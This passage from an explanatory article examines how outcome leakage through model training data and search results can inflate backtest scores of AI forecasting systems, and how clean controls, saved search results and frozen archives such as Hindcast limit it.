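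They prove that, without further assumptions, the improvement from leakage could be anything from zero to 0.90 in this example. The upper end is unrealistic because it requires an honest forecaster to be certain and wrong every time. If the honest score was no worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, the range shrinks to between zero and 0.15, which is still far too wide to settle a comparison between two good forecasters. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a model is free of leakage, because leakage may be hiding a real difference in difficulty.

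### What a clean control adds

Zhang and Stadie address this problem by comparing the model with a second one that could not have memorized the outcomes. If the first model does 0.05 better on the earlier questions and the second does 0.04 better, they attribute the remaining 0.01 to leakage. The two models don't have to be equally good, but the recency of the questions must affect them equally. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a carefully matched control with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated leakage for their main test model rose to 0.055. They had expected a weak control to produce this kind of false alarm.

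They also planted leaks to test their methods. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how the questions had resolved. With 64 such documents per question, that copy's Brier score was 0.063 better than the other's, and with none there was no meaningful difference. Another of their methods, which looks for a jump in scores at the cutoff, detected the planted leaks but estimated the average improvement at 0.052, about twice the true value of 0.024.

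Among current models, they found clear leakage only in GPT-5.5. Its advantage over related models, whose forecasts had been saved before the outcomes were known, was 0.078 larger on questions from before its December 2025 cutoff than on later questions. Comparisons with a matched control showed no significant leakage in five other models, but those tests could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.10. They would have missed an effect the size of the 0.0034 lead over the superforecasters.

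These results apply only partly to retrieved documents. The proof and the estimates assume a fixed model without search tools, so leakage stops at the model's knowledge cutoff. A search engine can return the outcome of a question from any date, so questions after the cutoff are no longer free of leaks, and search leaks need not produce a jump at the cutoff. An agent could pass the cutoff test while looking up answers to questions from before and after the cutoff.

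The negative result also applies when a model uses search, because search adds another unknown and no way to isolate it. A clean control can still be used, but both its evidence and its training data must be free of information from after the forecast date. For example, an evaluator could give the same model search results saved before an event and results from a later search, then compare the scores.

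### Comparisons with leak-free forecasts

The available references exclude different kinds of leaks. For the last column of the table, we assume the evaluator has chosen models whose training ended early enough.

| Reference | Later text on pages | Later ranking | Memorized outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live forecasts | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Search results saved live | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded for suitable models |
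| Bench to the Future | Excluded | Possible | Excluded for suitable models |
| *Hindcast* | Largely excluded | Reduced | Excluded for suitable models |
| Time Machine, checked against live scores | Reduced | Possible | Excluded for suitable models |

In the live test by Alur and colleagues, their system did slightly better than the market, with a Brier score of 0.1002 against 0.1111. In their backtest on similar markets, it had done worse than the market, scoring 0.126 against 0.111. If leaks had greatly inflated the backtest, the system should have done worse relative to the market in the live test than in the backtest.

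That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the size of any leak. The 64 markets all closed within days, so they are not typical of the full set. Without search, the system scored 0.3609 on them, much worse than always forecasting 50%. The sample is also far too small to detect a subtle effect. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting an average gap of 0.0034 would take about 15,000 questions.

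Alur and colleagues also compared 1,750 live forecasts with market prices instead of outcomes. The mean squared difference was 0.0522 with search and 0.0910 without. This suggests search helped the system find information traders were using, but a forecast close to the price can still be inaccurate. The team sampled 250 open markets a night for seven nights, which gives 1,750, so some markets may appear more than once.

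A more direct test would be to save a system's live forecasts, then rerun the same system on the same questions as a backtest after they resolve. The change in score would reflect the combined effect of leaked pages and ranking bias, and question difficulty would be the same in both runs.

Chai and colleagues instead compared scores on different questions, plotting backtest scores under the Agentic Time Machine against live scores from one week of the FutureX contest in May 2026. The correlation was 0.92. The plot's 11 points cover only five methods, three of which appear three times each. With five independent points, a correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to above 0.99. Four of the five methods use GPT-5.4, and the fifth uses Kimi K2.5.

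A strong correlation would show that the backtest ranks systems in roughly the right order, which helps a developer choose between them. It would not validate the scores themselves, since leaks that added ten points to every system's score would leave the correlation unchanged. It may also be weak evidence about the filter. GPT-5.4 also beat Kimi with unrestricted web access, 64.4 to 60.6, so the order of those two didn't depend on filtering.

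### What frozen archives can validate

El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, time-stamped copies of web pages instead of date-filtered search. These copies keep out later edits, but a search engine still has to rank them. According to Tao and colleagues, Bench to the Future searches its stored pages with live Google, so later events can still affect which pages the agent sees.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces web search with an archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each of 216 resolved Polymarket questions, the software returns only material created before the day preceding the market's close. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models. Qwen3-32B improved most in proportional terms, as its score fell from 0.234 to 0.179. This is good evidence that search can help forecasters even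 when it returns no leaked pages, which earlier backtests on the live web could not establish.

The size of the gain is less certain, because Ye and colleagues used the outcomes when choosing markets. They had a language model search the archive for evidence supporting the side that turned out to be right, and kept only markets where it rated the evidence as strong. Reddit would probably have helped less on markets chosen without knowledge of the outcomes. A market can also close after its result is public, so some of the permitted posts may report the outcome.

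Later events may even have influenced which posts are in the archive. Ye and colleagues dropped anything with a voting score below 5 and any post with fewer than three comments. Votes and comments take time to accumulate, so a prediction posted just before an event could have qualified because readers upvoted it after it came true. The post would have the right date and contain no later information, so an auditor would have no reason to flag it.

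Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by saving search results, which record each service's selection as well as the text. Given these search results, every model they tested forecast less accurately than the market. Their collection can be used to compare models that read the same results, but not to measure an agent's skill at searching, because the queries are fixed. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) presents a benchmark that lets agents search more freely by combining an archive with date-limited access to the live web. The live access brings back the risks of later edits and rankings.
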